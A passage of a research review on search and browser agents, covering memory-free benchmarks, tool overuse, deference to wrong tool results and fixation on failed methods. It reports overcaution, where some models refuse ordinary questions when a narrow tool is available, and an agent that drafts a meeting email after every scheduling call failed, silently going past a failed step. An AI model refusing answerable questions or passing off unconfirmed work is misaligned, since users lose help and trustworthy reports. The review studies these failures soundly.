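WebDetective also scores how well models decline to answer when they lack the evidence. GPT-5 scored only 8.9 out of 100. Three models from the same families as those in the blocked-evidence test did better. GLM-4.5 scored 34.8, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 36.5, and a version of Kimi-K2 scored 28.8. Their successors may therefore have declined some of the questions in the blocked-evidence test, though probably not most.

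### Where the queries come from

*LiveBrowseComp* also used BrowseComp-Plus to trace each query to its source. It attributed a query to the model if the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and to search if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries came from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% later in the run. After a failed search, agents often just rephrased the query.

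We'd expect this from an agent that guesses and then checks, which can be a good way to do research. A BrowseComp question describes its target through clues, such as an institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation in 2003. A person with relevant knowledge would think of a likely institution and look it up, and that query would count as coming from memory. Guessing first is a problem only if the agent accepts weak confirmation or can't abandon a wrong guess, and we can't tell whether it does either just from where its queries originate.

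The team's second measure comes closer to showing harm. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the team checked whether the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. It appeared in 24.7% of cases for GLM-5.1 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, and two other models were in between.

These rates depend on the measure. Chen, Ma and colleagues asked agents to cite their sources, then measured what share of the supporting documents the agents had retrieved were cited in their answers. With the team's best search system, the share was between 56% and 78% for the nine models measured. The two teams tested different models, and an agent can cite a document that never influenced its search. On the other hand, an agent might use a document after more than three rounds. Agents probably overlook a good deal of useful evidence, but two-thirds is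 not a reliable estimate of how much.

### Questions too recent to remember

*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that depend on recent facts to test search without help from memory. It draws on records published in the previous 90 days by six regularly updated sources, covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. It excludes famous events, since models can pick these up quickly through further training, and facts that might still change, such as a film's total earnings. These filters cut the news source from 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

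Annotators turned the remaining records into questions. They had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions to qualify. Each new question needed at least one clue from the past 90 days, and its answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question.

One question asks for the title of a film by two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting method that starts every cycle at zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

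Other people then checked each question for flaws. The team discarded a question if any of three annotators solved it within 30 minutes, if another answer also fit, or if older pages could replace all the recent ones. Some answers are still old facts. For example, one answer is 2020, the year of an earlier software vulnerability, and only a clue leading to it is new.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models tested averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The team describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its table shows somewhat smaller drops, from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0, with an average of about 29.

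The team attributes the drop to the loss of memory. If that were the main cause, scores should have dropped more for models that knew more BrowseComp answers. We can check this in the table, which covers the six models in the blocked-evidence test that have published closed-book scores. The closed-book column is pass@4, and the next two columns are averages over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, no tools | BrowseComp, search | LiveBrowseComp, search | Drop in points |
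|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

The link between a model's closed-book score and the size of its drop is weak at best. MiniMax M2.5 answered about twice as many questions correctly from memory as GLM 5.1, but its score fell slightly less. Six models are too few to rule out a link, and having four guesses may have raised MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score more than the others'. But the drop probably has other causes too.

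To check whether greater difficulty was the explanation, the team had a separate group of people attempt both benchmarks. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, and took about as long on each. This is fairly good evidence that the new questions are not harder for people.

They could still be harder for agents for reasons other than memory. The agents read a tool's text summaries of pages, while people presumably used ordinary browsers. Several of the sources are large databases, where filtering and sorting might help a lot.

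Two other results fit the team's explanation. On BrowseComp, agents finished a cluster of questions within a few turns, as they would if they already suspected the answer and only had to confirm it. That cluster largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp. The ranking of models also changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

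### Other ways to take memory out

Asking about recent facts doesn't always prevent models from answering without search as well as it did here. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) also asks about recent news, but models with no internet access still answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of its questions correctly. *LiveNewsBench* reviewed these correct answers and found that models had sometimes reasoned their way to them from general knowledge. LiveBrowseComp's closed-book scores are probably lower because it also selects for obscure facts and asks multi-step questions.

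EvoBrowseComp, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, falls between the two. A group of AI agents wrote its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, whose answers are based on facts from 2026. On the English questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without. On the Chinese questions, it scored 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without. Most other models scored below 5% without tools.

Wang and colleagues also found that three models scored 23 to 28 points lower on their English tests than on BrowseComp. But they took the BrowseComp scores from the developers' reports and limited their own tests to 40 tool calls, which affected scores considerably. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 16.5% at its highest reasoning setting, where it exceeded the limit on 75.5% of questions, and 34.5% at a lower setting, where it exceeded the limit on 38.8%.

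*LiveBrowseComp* may have a milder version of this problem. It gives DeepSeek v3.2 a BrowseComp score of 51.4%, the same score that Wang and colleagues took from the developer. If *LiveBrowseComp* also took some of its BrowseComp scores from developers, part of the drop comes from a change of scaffold.

*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by inventing the facts. Its 1,608 questions are about imaginary future events involving real athletes, companies and brands. A language model acts as the search engine, writing news snippets based on a fixed list of facts for each question. It reveals a fact only when the agent searches for that fact alone, so pasting in the whole question reveals none of them.

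Given all the facts, eight models answered between 67% and 91% of the questions correctly. When they had to search without guidance, the top scorer, MindWatcher 32B, got 38.6%, down from 85.0%, and GPT-5 got 33.2%. The agents often answered before they had found enough information, and their queries became less productive as the run went on. The models could not have memorized the answers, so memory can't explain these failures. Some of the drop on LiveBrowseComp may likewise come from poor searching that memory had hidden on BrowseComp.

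Agents can still guess answers when the facts are invented. GPT-5 found on average 19.2% of the facts behind each question. If it could answer correctly only after finding every fact, its accuracy would be at most 19.2%. Its accuracy was higher, so it must have answered at least 14% of the questions correctly without finding all the facts. Many of the questions compare two teams or products, and an agent can sometimes pick the right one on partial evidence.

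### Why a search agent is not a memory-free baseline

A browser agent and a search agent that run on the same model have the same memorized information, so a comparison between them shouldn't treat the search agent as working without memory. Memory can supply the search agent's answer, shape its queries and influence which results it accepts.

A simple model shows how this can distort a comparison. Let $m$ be the share of questions the model can answer from memory, $k$ the share of those that it still gets right once it has tools, and $s$ its success rate on the rest. Its score is then

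$$mk + (1-m)s.$$

Memory can make the difference between tools look smaller than it is. Suppose the model already knows 40% of the answers and both agents get those questions right. If the search agent finds 50% of the remaining answers and the browser agent finds 40%, their scores are 70% and 64%, so a ten-point difference in what they find becomes a six-point difference in score.

Memory can also make agents' scores differ when their tools are equally good. Suppose the model knows 40% of the answers, and both agents find half of the rest. If the search agent still correctly answers 90% of the questions the model knows and the browser agent only 60%, they score 66% and 54%. The browser agent does worse because it makes less use of its memory, which is the reverse of the explanation based on remembered addresses.

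Nobody seems to have measured $k$ for a browser agent. In the blocked-evidence test, the search agents kept at most about a quarter of their closed-book answers on average, so $k$ can be very low when search results are bad. A browser agent reading long, cluttered pages might lose more answers than a search agent reading clean text.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a model that answers fewer questions correctly from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) chose Qwen3-32B over DeepSeek to write answers from evidence that other agents had collected, so that better searching would show up more clearly in the scores. With no evidence, Qwen3-32B exactly matched 18.6% of the answers to the paper's 3,869 test questions, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek. Choosing Qwen3-32B roughly halves $m$ but leaves it well above zero.

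Questions like those in LiveBrowseComp bring $m$ close to zero, so the score mostly reflects what the agent finds by searching. But the model can still remember where to look. A model that has never heard of an eight-minute film from March 2026 may know the address of a large film database, and one asked about a new software flaw may know where the US government lists such flaws.

This would make such questions a good test of direct navigation. If the same model answered them as a search agent and as a browser agent, remembered answers could explain very little of the difference in performance, but remembered addresses could still help explain it. *LiveBrowseComp* tested only search agents. Their page-fetching tool took an address as input, so they might also have gone straight to these databases, but the published results don't include how often they did.

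## Do models trust their memory too much or their tools too much?

Models make both errors, and the same model can rely too much on tools for arithmetic and too little for factual questions. The last section covered intrinsic knowledge dependence, in which an agent answers from memory and searches mainly to confirm its answer. Tool overuse is the opposite error, in which a model calls a tool when it could have answered correctly without it. A model can also trust a tool's result too much and replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

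A browser agent can make both errors in one lookup, as when it opens a remembered address and accepts the outdated figure there.

### Calling tools for questions the model can answer

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as easy for a model if it got at least half of those attempts right, and as hard otherwise. The models then tried the problems again with an optional Python tool. The table shows seven of the models.

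| Model | Easy, no tool | Easy, with tool | Calls per easy problem | Hard, no tool | Hard, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.2% | 97.6% | 0.37 | 10.4% | 16.7% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9% | 96.9% | 1.20 | 19.3% | 52.7% |
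| ReTool-32B | 98.1% | 91.8% | 3.09 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 39.4% | 0.70 | 23.2% | 8.9% |

With the tool, 14 of the 16 models did worse on easy problems, while most did better on hard ones. The models also called the tool almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones.

The design exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because the same eight attempts both sorted the problems and served as the baseline. If a model solves a problem half the time, luck decides whether that problem lands in the easy group or the hard one. If the model tried again, even without a tool, its score would tend to fall on the easy problems and rise on the hard ones. This can't explain much of Gemini 3 Pro's 11-point loss, though, since a model that scores 98% on its easy problems has few borderline ones among them.

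GPT-5.2 called the tool on at most one easy problem in ten, yet its score fell by 4.3 points. If the calls caused the whole loss, more than 40% of them must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Simply having the tool in the prompt probably caused some of the loss.

Zeng and colleagues argue that models misjudge what they know. To measure each model's knowledge, they had it attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. When given tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls per problem on those it had got right more than 90% of the time, and often made none on those it had got right less than 20% of the time. The exact call rates are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports fewer than one call per problem for Qwen3-8B on both easy and hard GSM8K problems. The finding that knowledge and tool calls had no clear link is more convincing, because it appeared in several models.

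### Why final-answer rewards encourage extra calls

Many models learn to use tools through reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Zeng and colleagues describe the resulting incentive with a simple model. Let $P_{\text{tool}}$ and $P_{\text{mem}}$ be the chances of a correct answer with and without the tool, $R$ the reward for a correct answer, $\Delta C$ the extra cost of the call, and $\lambda$ the weight that training gives to cost. A call pays if

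$$P_{\text{tool}} - P_{\text{mem}} > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C.$$

A reward based only on the final answer puts no penalty on tool calls ($\lambda = 0$), so a call increases the expected reward even if it raises the chance of success by only one in ten thousand. A model can therefore learn to call tools constantly, even if it can predict perfectly which questions it would answer correctly from memory.

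This explains wasteful calls but not harmful ones. With $\lambda = 0$, a model that judged both chances correctly would never make a call that lowered its accuracy. The losses on easy problems must have another cause, such as the model underrating its memory or overrating the tool.

During this kind of training, Qwen2.5-7B went from making 2.2 tool calls per problem to making 6.8 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Some of the extra calls may have been useful, because its score on the 2024 AIME also rose from 10.4% to 40.0%.

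The team then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct solution, compared with a reward of 1 for the answer. Across three mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls per problem fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A 32-billion-parameter model made about 60% fewer calls and gained 0.9 points. This is good evidence that the reward caused many of the unnecessary calls. However, the penalty may lower accuracy on hard problems, since the smaller model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 40.0% to 35.8%.

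In another experiment, the team trained models to prefer correct solutions with few tool calls over solutions with many. ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about 3 points. The team takes this as evidence that models misjudge their knowledge, but this training would reduce calls whatever the original cause.

All of these experiments used mathematics and a Python tool, and extra calls may be less wasteful in web lookups.

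### Losing answers without calling the tool

Merely having a tool available can stop some models from answering. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions that need no tool, such as the capital of Australia. They asked the same questions again with a related but useless tool available, such as one that looks up a place's current population. The last column shows how adding an instruction about the tool changed the results.

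| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool | Correct, tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
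| All six | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% | 88.0% |

Flash-Lite lost 380 answers but called the tool only 39 times, so at least 341 of the losses involved no call. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. Llama 3.3 70B lost nearly as many answers but called the tool on most questions, so needless calls probably explain more of its losses. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected.

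Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. They gave the models an instruction, which they describe as one sentence but print as four, saying that tools are optional, that having one doesn't restrict which questions the models may answer, and that they should answer from their own knowledge when the tool doesn't fit. The instruction raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 45.6 points and Flash-Lite's by 41.0, which supports the explanation.

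The instruction lowered accuracy for four of the six models on a matching set of 500 questions that did call for the tool. GPT-OSS 20B used the tool on 72.4% of them, down from 94.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, and two other models had smaller drops. But Flash-Lite rose from 78.8% to 95.8% and Llama 3.3 70B from 35.0% to 87.2%, so the average across the six models still rose from 79.7% to 88.2%.

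Each question ran only once per condition, and a Gemini model judged the answers, but neither problem could plausibly produce a 76-point drop. A browser may cause a smaller drop than a weather tool, because it has no narrow subject that a model could mistake for a limit on which questions to answer.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Search can also make a model answer when it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search when it no longer improves the response. Its test set, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out something essential, such as which Georgia the user means. The other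 half are similar questions that do have answers.

Giving nine models a Wikipedia search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The share of unanswerable questions that they correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, are relative changes. Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from declining 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, so for a typical model in this test, search improved accuracy on answerable questions much more than it reduced correct refusals.

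To count unnecessary searches, the team took runs that ended in a correct response and found the fewest searches each run needed. Models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is an excess of 70.5%, but only about one extra search for every four questions.

Raising o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19 improved its accuracy on answerable questions only up to about seven searches. Over the same range, the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

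Whether models declined to answer depended heavily on what the search returned. Across six models, they declined at least 89% of the time when all the relevant documents suggested that a question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. The two groups contain different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. The web has far more pages that state facts than pages that explain why nobody knows something, so a model that keeps searching whenever a search fails will tend to find something that looks like an answer.

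Prompts that encouraged models to consider declining raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined by 11.5 points on average, but lowered their performance on answerable ones by about 1.6 points.

### Following a tool that is wrong

*MemToC* tests what a model does when its memory and its tool disagree. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked models 542 factual questions without tools and required a best guess. They then asked again with a tool result that they had made either right or wrong. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters behaved much alike:

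| Memory | Tool | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% |

The researchers examined 120 responses that had followed a wrong result, and none mentioned the disagreement. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, kept its correct answer in only 21% of cases.

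Following the tool may still be the best policy for such models. Let $m$ be the chance that memory is right and $t$ the chance that the tool is right, and assume that the two are independent. If exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the tool is

$$\frac{t(1-m)}{t(1-m) + m(1-t)},$$

which is above one half whenever $t > m$. Llama 3.1 8B's memory was right on about 30% of these questions. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 95%, so the model should nearly always follow the tool. But if the model is 98% sure of a particular fact, the same tool is right in only about 16% of such conflicts. A good policy therefore requires the model to know how reliable its memory is on each question, as well as on average.

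Making a model more distrustful of its tools in general can also lead it to reject correct results. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to judge which source was more likely to be correct, it kept its right answers 32 points more often but followed correct tools 9 points less often. It also became far less likely to decline to answer after the tool returned an error.

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports the most extreme deference to a tool. Its agents sorted research papers into 40 subjects and could consult a graph neural network, a model that had learned to predict a paper's subject from its text and citations. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent's answer matched the network's prediction 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. The agent could also request a score meant to flag the network's likely errors, but in 83% of cases it made just one tool call.

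The prompt told the agent to consult its tools before answering, so the result shows whether the agent accepts their output, not whether it would choose to consult them. Accepting the output was also sensible. On papers whose citation neighbours mostly shared their subject, the network was right 71% of the time, compared with 42% for the agent without tools. The network was also more accurate on the other papers.

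Wang and Vemuri measure how much deference lowers an agent's score by comparing the deferring agent with an ideal chooser, which picks the best of several agents' answers for each paper. The chooser scored 93% on that same group of papers, 22 points above the deferring agent. But one of the agents it chose from had a tool for reading neighbouring papers' subjects, which the deferring agent did not have, so the gap overstates what better judgment alone could have gained.

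The near-total agreement is partly specific to Qwen models. In a follow-up with English prompts, Mistral-7B matched the network 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%. Mistral-7B scored 32% and OLMo-2-7B 36%, both below the network's 49%.

Search can have the same effect on questions that a model could answer from memory. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B tools for web search, code and files. Its score rose from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA but fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The drop on GPQA amounts to only ten questions, but the tools also lowered the score when Qwen3-8B reasoned first, and they lowered Qwen3-32B's score both with and without that reasoning.

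The team's examples show two ways an agent can fail by relying too much on search. In one, the model remembered an identifier correctly, but a search returned a wrong one, which the agent used in its calculation. In the other, the search found nothing and the agent gave no answer, although the model had answered correctly without tools. The team also saw the agent rely too much on its own assumptions. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it sometimes wrote queries to confirm its first guess or decided that a source was unavailable without trying to open it.

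Agents that browse the web show both kinds of overreliance on tools. *The Web Tool Trap*, a short paper by Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026), reports results for ten models on 1,500 questions. The rate of unnecessary searches ranged from 24.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 52.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. The same two models had the lowest and highest rates of adopting false information they had retrieved, at 28.0% and 67.7%. The paper doesn't explain how searches were judged unnecessary, so the ranking of models by unnecessary searches is more informative than the percentages.

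### A table that holds both errors

Whether a tool call is a mistake depends on what the model would have answered without it.

| | Model uses the tool | Model doesn't use the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory is right** | Overuse: a wasted call, and a lost answer if the model follows a bad result | Good choice |
| **Memory is wrong** | Good choice, if the tool can help | Underuse: a wrong answer from memory |

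Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) filled in such a table for four models in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They ran each model ten times without tools on 4,000 arithmetic problems and on the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it got any of the ten attempts wrong. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called the tool.

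We calculated the last column of the table below from their counts. It shows the share of mistaken choices we would expect if the model made the same number of calls but chose the questions at random. If a model needs the tool on a share $n$ of questions and calls it on a share $r$, the expected share of mistaken choices is $r(1-n) + (1-r)n$.

| Task and model | Needed the tool | Called it | Needless calls | Missed calls | Total mistaken | Expected at random |
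|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 49.1% | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% | 49.4% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 18.4% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6% | 18.9% | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 44.1% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B | 52.1% | 28.2% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| Factual, Qwen3-8B | 26.3% | 21.7% | 13.2% | 17.9% | 31.1% | 36.6% |
| Factual, Qwen3-4B | 31.3% | 35.7% | 23.1% | 18.7% | 41.8% | 44.7% |
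| Factual, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 26.9% | 14.9% | 15.9% | 30.8% | 39.8% |
| Factual, Llama 3.2 3B | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 32.8% | 36.2% |

The models chose only slightly better than chance, and Llama 3.2 3B did worse than chance on arithmetic. A model that can't tell which questions it can answer from memory will make needless tool calls and also miss necessary ones.

The number of calls is a poor measure of overuse or underuse. Qwen3-4B called the calculator on 18.4% of arithmetic problems, close to the 20.9% where it needed it. But about two-thirds of its calls were needless, and it didn't call the calculator on 70% of the problems where it needed help. Llama 3.1 8B called at nearly the same rate but needed the tool twice as often, so its main error was underuse. Making either model call more or less often would mostly replace one error with the other.

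Call rates are also a poor measure of harm. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, models that had learned tool use through reinforcement learning made 65% more calls on easy problems than ordinary open models. But they lost 3.3 points on those problems, while the ordinary open models lost 14.5.

### Is poor self-knowledge the cause?

The type of error depends on the task as well as the model. Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator but slightly underused search, while Qwen3-4B did the reverse. Poor self-knowledge can explain this pattern and a general preference for tools or for memory can't, but the same data also contain evidence against the self-knowledge explanation.

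Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model needed the tool. In the two models they traced in detail, most wrong choices about using the tool came when the classifier was right but the model acted otherwise. They conclude that models often recognise that they need a tool but fail to act on it, which they call a "knowing-doing gap".

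The researchers then used the classifier to force or block tool calls on new questions. Qwen3-8B's share of mistaken choices about whether to call a tool fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 37.8% to 14.8% on arithmetic and from 28.7% to 15.9% on factual questions. So the models' internal activity contains useful information about what they can answer without a tool, but they normally make poor use of it.

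It is less clear that the models recognise their own limits. An arithmetic problem's difficulty shows in its length and the size of its numbers, so the classifier could just be detecting long problems. Factual questions give fewer clues, and the classifier was generally less accurate on them. Poor self-knowledge is therefore a better explanation for errors on factual questions, which are closer to web lookups, than for errors on arithmetic.

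The definition of need is also strict. A model counts as needing the tool even if it answers correctly from memory in nine out of ten attempts, so some of the missed calls were reasonable decisions not to use it.

The results from Paturi and colleagues don't fit the account well either. Most of Flash-Lite's losses fall in the top right cell of the two-by-two table, where the model can answer from memory, doesn't call the tool and should have been correct. A short note about the tool's purpose recovered more than half of the lost answers, so the model probably misinterpreted the task rather than misjudged what it could answer from memory.

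Even a complete two-by-two table would not show when a browser agent relies on memory to decide where to look. An agent that opens an address from memory would count as a tool user.

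## Why do agents persist with an approach that has failed?

Agents persist partly because they copy what they did earlier in a run, and partly because many failures aren't obvious. Fixation means staying with a first address, hypothesis or method after evidence that it has failed. It makes an agent less likely to search after opening a dead address, which lowers $d$ in the earlier calculation of when guessing first is worthwhile.

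### Fixation in people and in models

The classic evidence in people comes from experiments that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several similar problems, they had to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works, but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is simpler. Many participants used the long method anyway, while people without the practice mostly found the short one. Luchins called this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

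The old method still worked on these problems. Luchins also set problems that only the short method solves, such as getting 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. Many people who had practised the old method got stuck on those, which is closer to fixation as defined here.

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to language models with 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Players sort 16 clues into four groups, and some clues seem to fit the wrong group. GPT-4 did significantly worse than expert human players, but a low score alone doesn't show that the misleading clues caused it.

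The analogy with people is loose. Practice changes a person's memory, but a model's weights stay the same during a run, so any habit it picks up then must come from its input text. A remembered web address comes from training instead, and the agent may never have used it before. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compare their agents with Luchins's subjects but claim only that the behaviour looks similar.

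### Opening the same dead address three times

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes an agent that reads an error correctly and still repeats the action. This is the shopping agent from earlier that tries to open homepage.com. It must find out what customers say about a brush from Sephora, and give the total costs of the latest cancelled order and the latest pending one. It starts on the shop's homepage but leaves to look for Sephora. The homepage.com address leads to a local server that doesn't respond.

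The agent writes that the server might not be running or that the address might be wrong, then opens the same address again. After the second error, it writes that the address is not accessible and opens it a third time. It could have gone back to the shop and looked up at least the two orders. WebArena's instructions make the first attempt reasonable, and a second could be worth trying in case the fault was temporary, but the third is hard to defend.

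This text may not be an ordinary log. The paper labels it a raw trace, but also describes its short examples as small scenarios written around failure patterns that others had reported.

The paper doesn't measure how often agents persist with a failed approach. A judge model sorted failed runs into seven categories and put no failed web runs in the one that covers repeated and compounding mistakes. The behavior could still be common, because the judge could have classified it as a planning error (74.9% of failed web runs) or a problem with the environment (11.3%).

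### How often do web agents turn back?

In *Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that web agents backtracked in about 8% to 16% of their runs on WebArena, and they give a range of 30% to 50% for people. They counted the browser's "go back" action and `goto`, which opens an address, as backtracking. The last column below adds their figures for the two actions.

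| | Runs with any backtracking | Backtracking as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| SteP | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| WebArena's own agent | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AgentOccam-J | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| People | 30–50% (unit not stated) | |

The human range comes from two studies of web browsing, published in 2001 and 2007, and Mo and colleagues don't state whether it is a share of sessions or of actions. If it is a share of actions, the last column is the right comparison, and the gap is far wider than it first appears. Both studies also predate WebArena by more than a decade, so their participants were doing different tasks on an older web.

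The agents' figures are also flawed. They count every `goto` as turning back, even when an agent opens a new page from memory, and they miss returns to an earlier page made by clicking a link. When three annotators checked 100 tasks by hand, including these clicks raised AgentOccam-J's figure from 16% to 22% and SteP's from 5% to 6%.

Backtracking more often doesn't reliably help either. Mo and colleagues tested several versions of their own agent on Qwen2.5-72B. One backtracked in 39.0% of runs and completed 28.5% of tasks, while another backtracked in only 12.8% and completed 27.6%. AgentOccam-J completed 45.7% of tasks with GPT-4 Turbo but 28.6% with Qwen2.5-72B, even though it backtracked more often with Qwen (24.8% of runs) than in its published runs, which presumably used GPT-4 Turbo. A stronger model may take fewer wrong turns, so a low rate of backtracking is weak evidence of fixation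 unless researchers also know how often the agent had a reason to backtrack.

### When the working tool changes

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, deliberately gave that reason to agents. The test is based on a card-sorting test for people, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Agents handled 90 requests to schedule meetings, using three groups of five tools. All 15 tools did the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and the tool descriptions didn't indicate which. A tool that didn't work returned only a failure signal.

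After request 15, the first group stopped working and the second started. After request 40, Ye split each run into three copies: one in which nothing changed, one in which the first group started working again, and one in which the third group worked for the first time. The table shows the share of requests that each model completed after this split, over 16 runs.

| Model | No change | First group returns | Third group takes over |
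|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when it needed tools that had never worked before. Some reluctance to try them makes sense, since an agent that had called them earlier would have seen them fail. But the models needed these tools for a stretch of 25 requests, and trying one more tool takes a single call.

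In one DeepSeek run, the model settled on the first group of tools at the start and kept calling two of them through both changes. At request 41, it wrote "All failed. Afternoon: 1:30 PM with Room 2A. Draft." It had taken the time from a tool for comparing time zones and drafted the email without getting an answer from a scheduling tool. It handled the other requests in that stretch the same way.

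An agent can fixate on a tool only after settling on it, so some of these failures have another cause. DeepSeek had settled on the second group in 12 of 16 runs before the change, and Gemini in 10. In those runs, when they missed the working tools after the change, DeepSeek went back to the second group every time and Gemini 93% of the time. MiMo had settled in only two runs, so most of its failures came from never finding a stable choice.

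Ye's main score can also make a cautious agent look stuck. If $s_k$ is the share of an agent's calls that go to the working group after change $k$, its set-shifting accuracy is

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

When the third group took over, GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 and DeepSeek 0.38, although GPT-5.5 completed far more requests. GPT-5.5 often called all three groups on the same request, so it wasted calls but usually included one that worked. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller test of six runs, and completed 99% of requests after the third group took over.

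### Experience that has gone out of date

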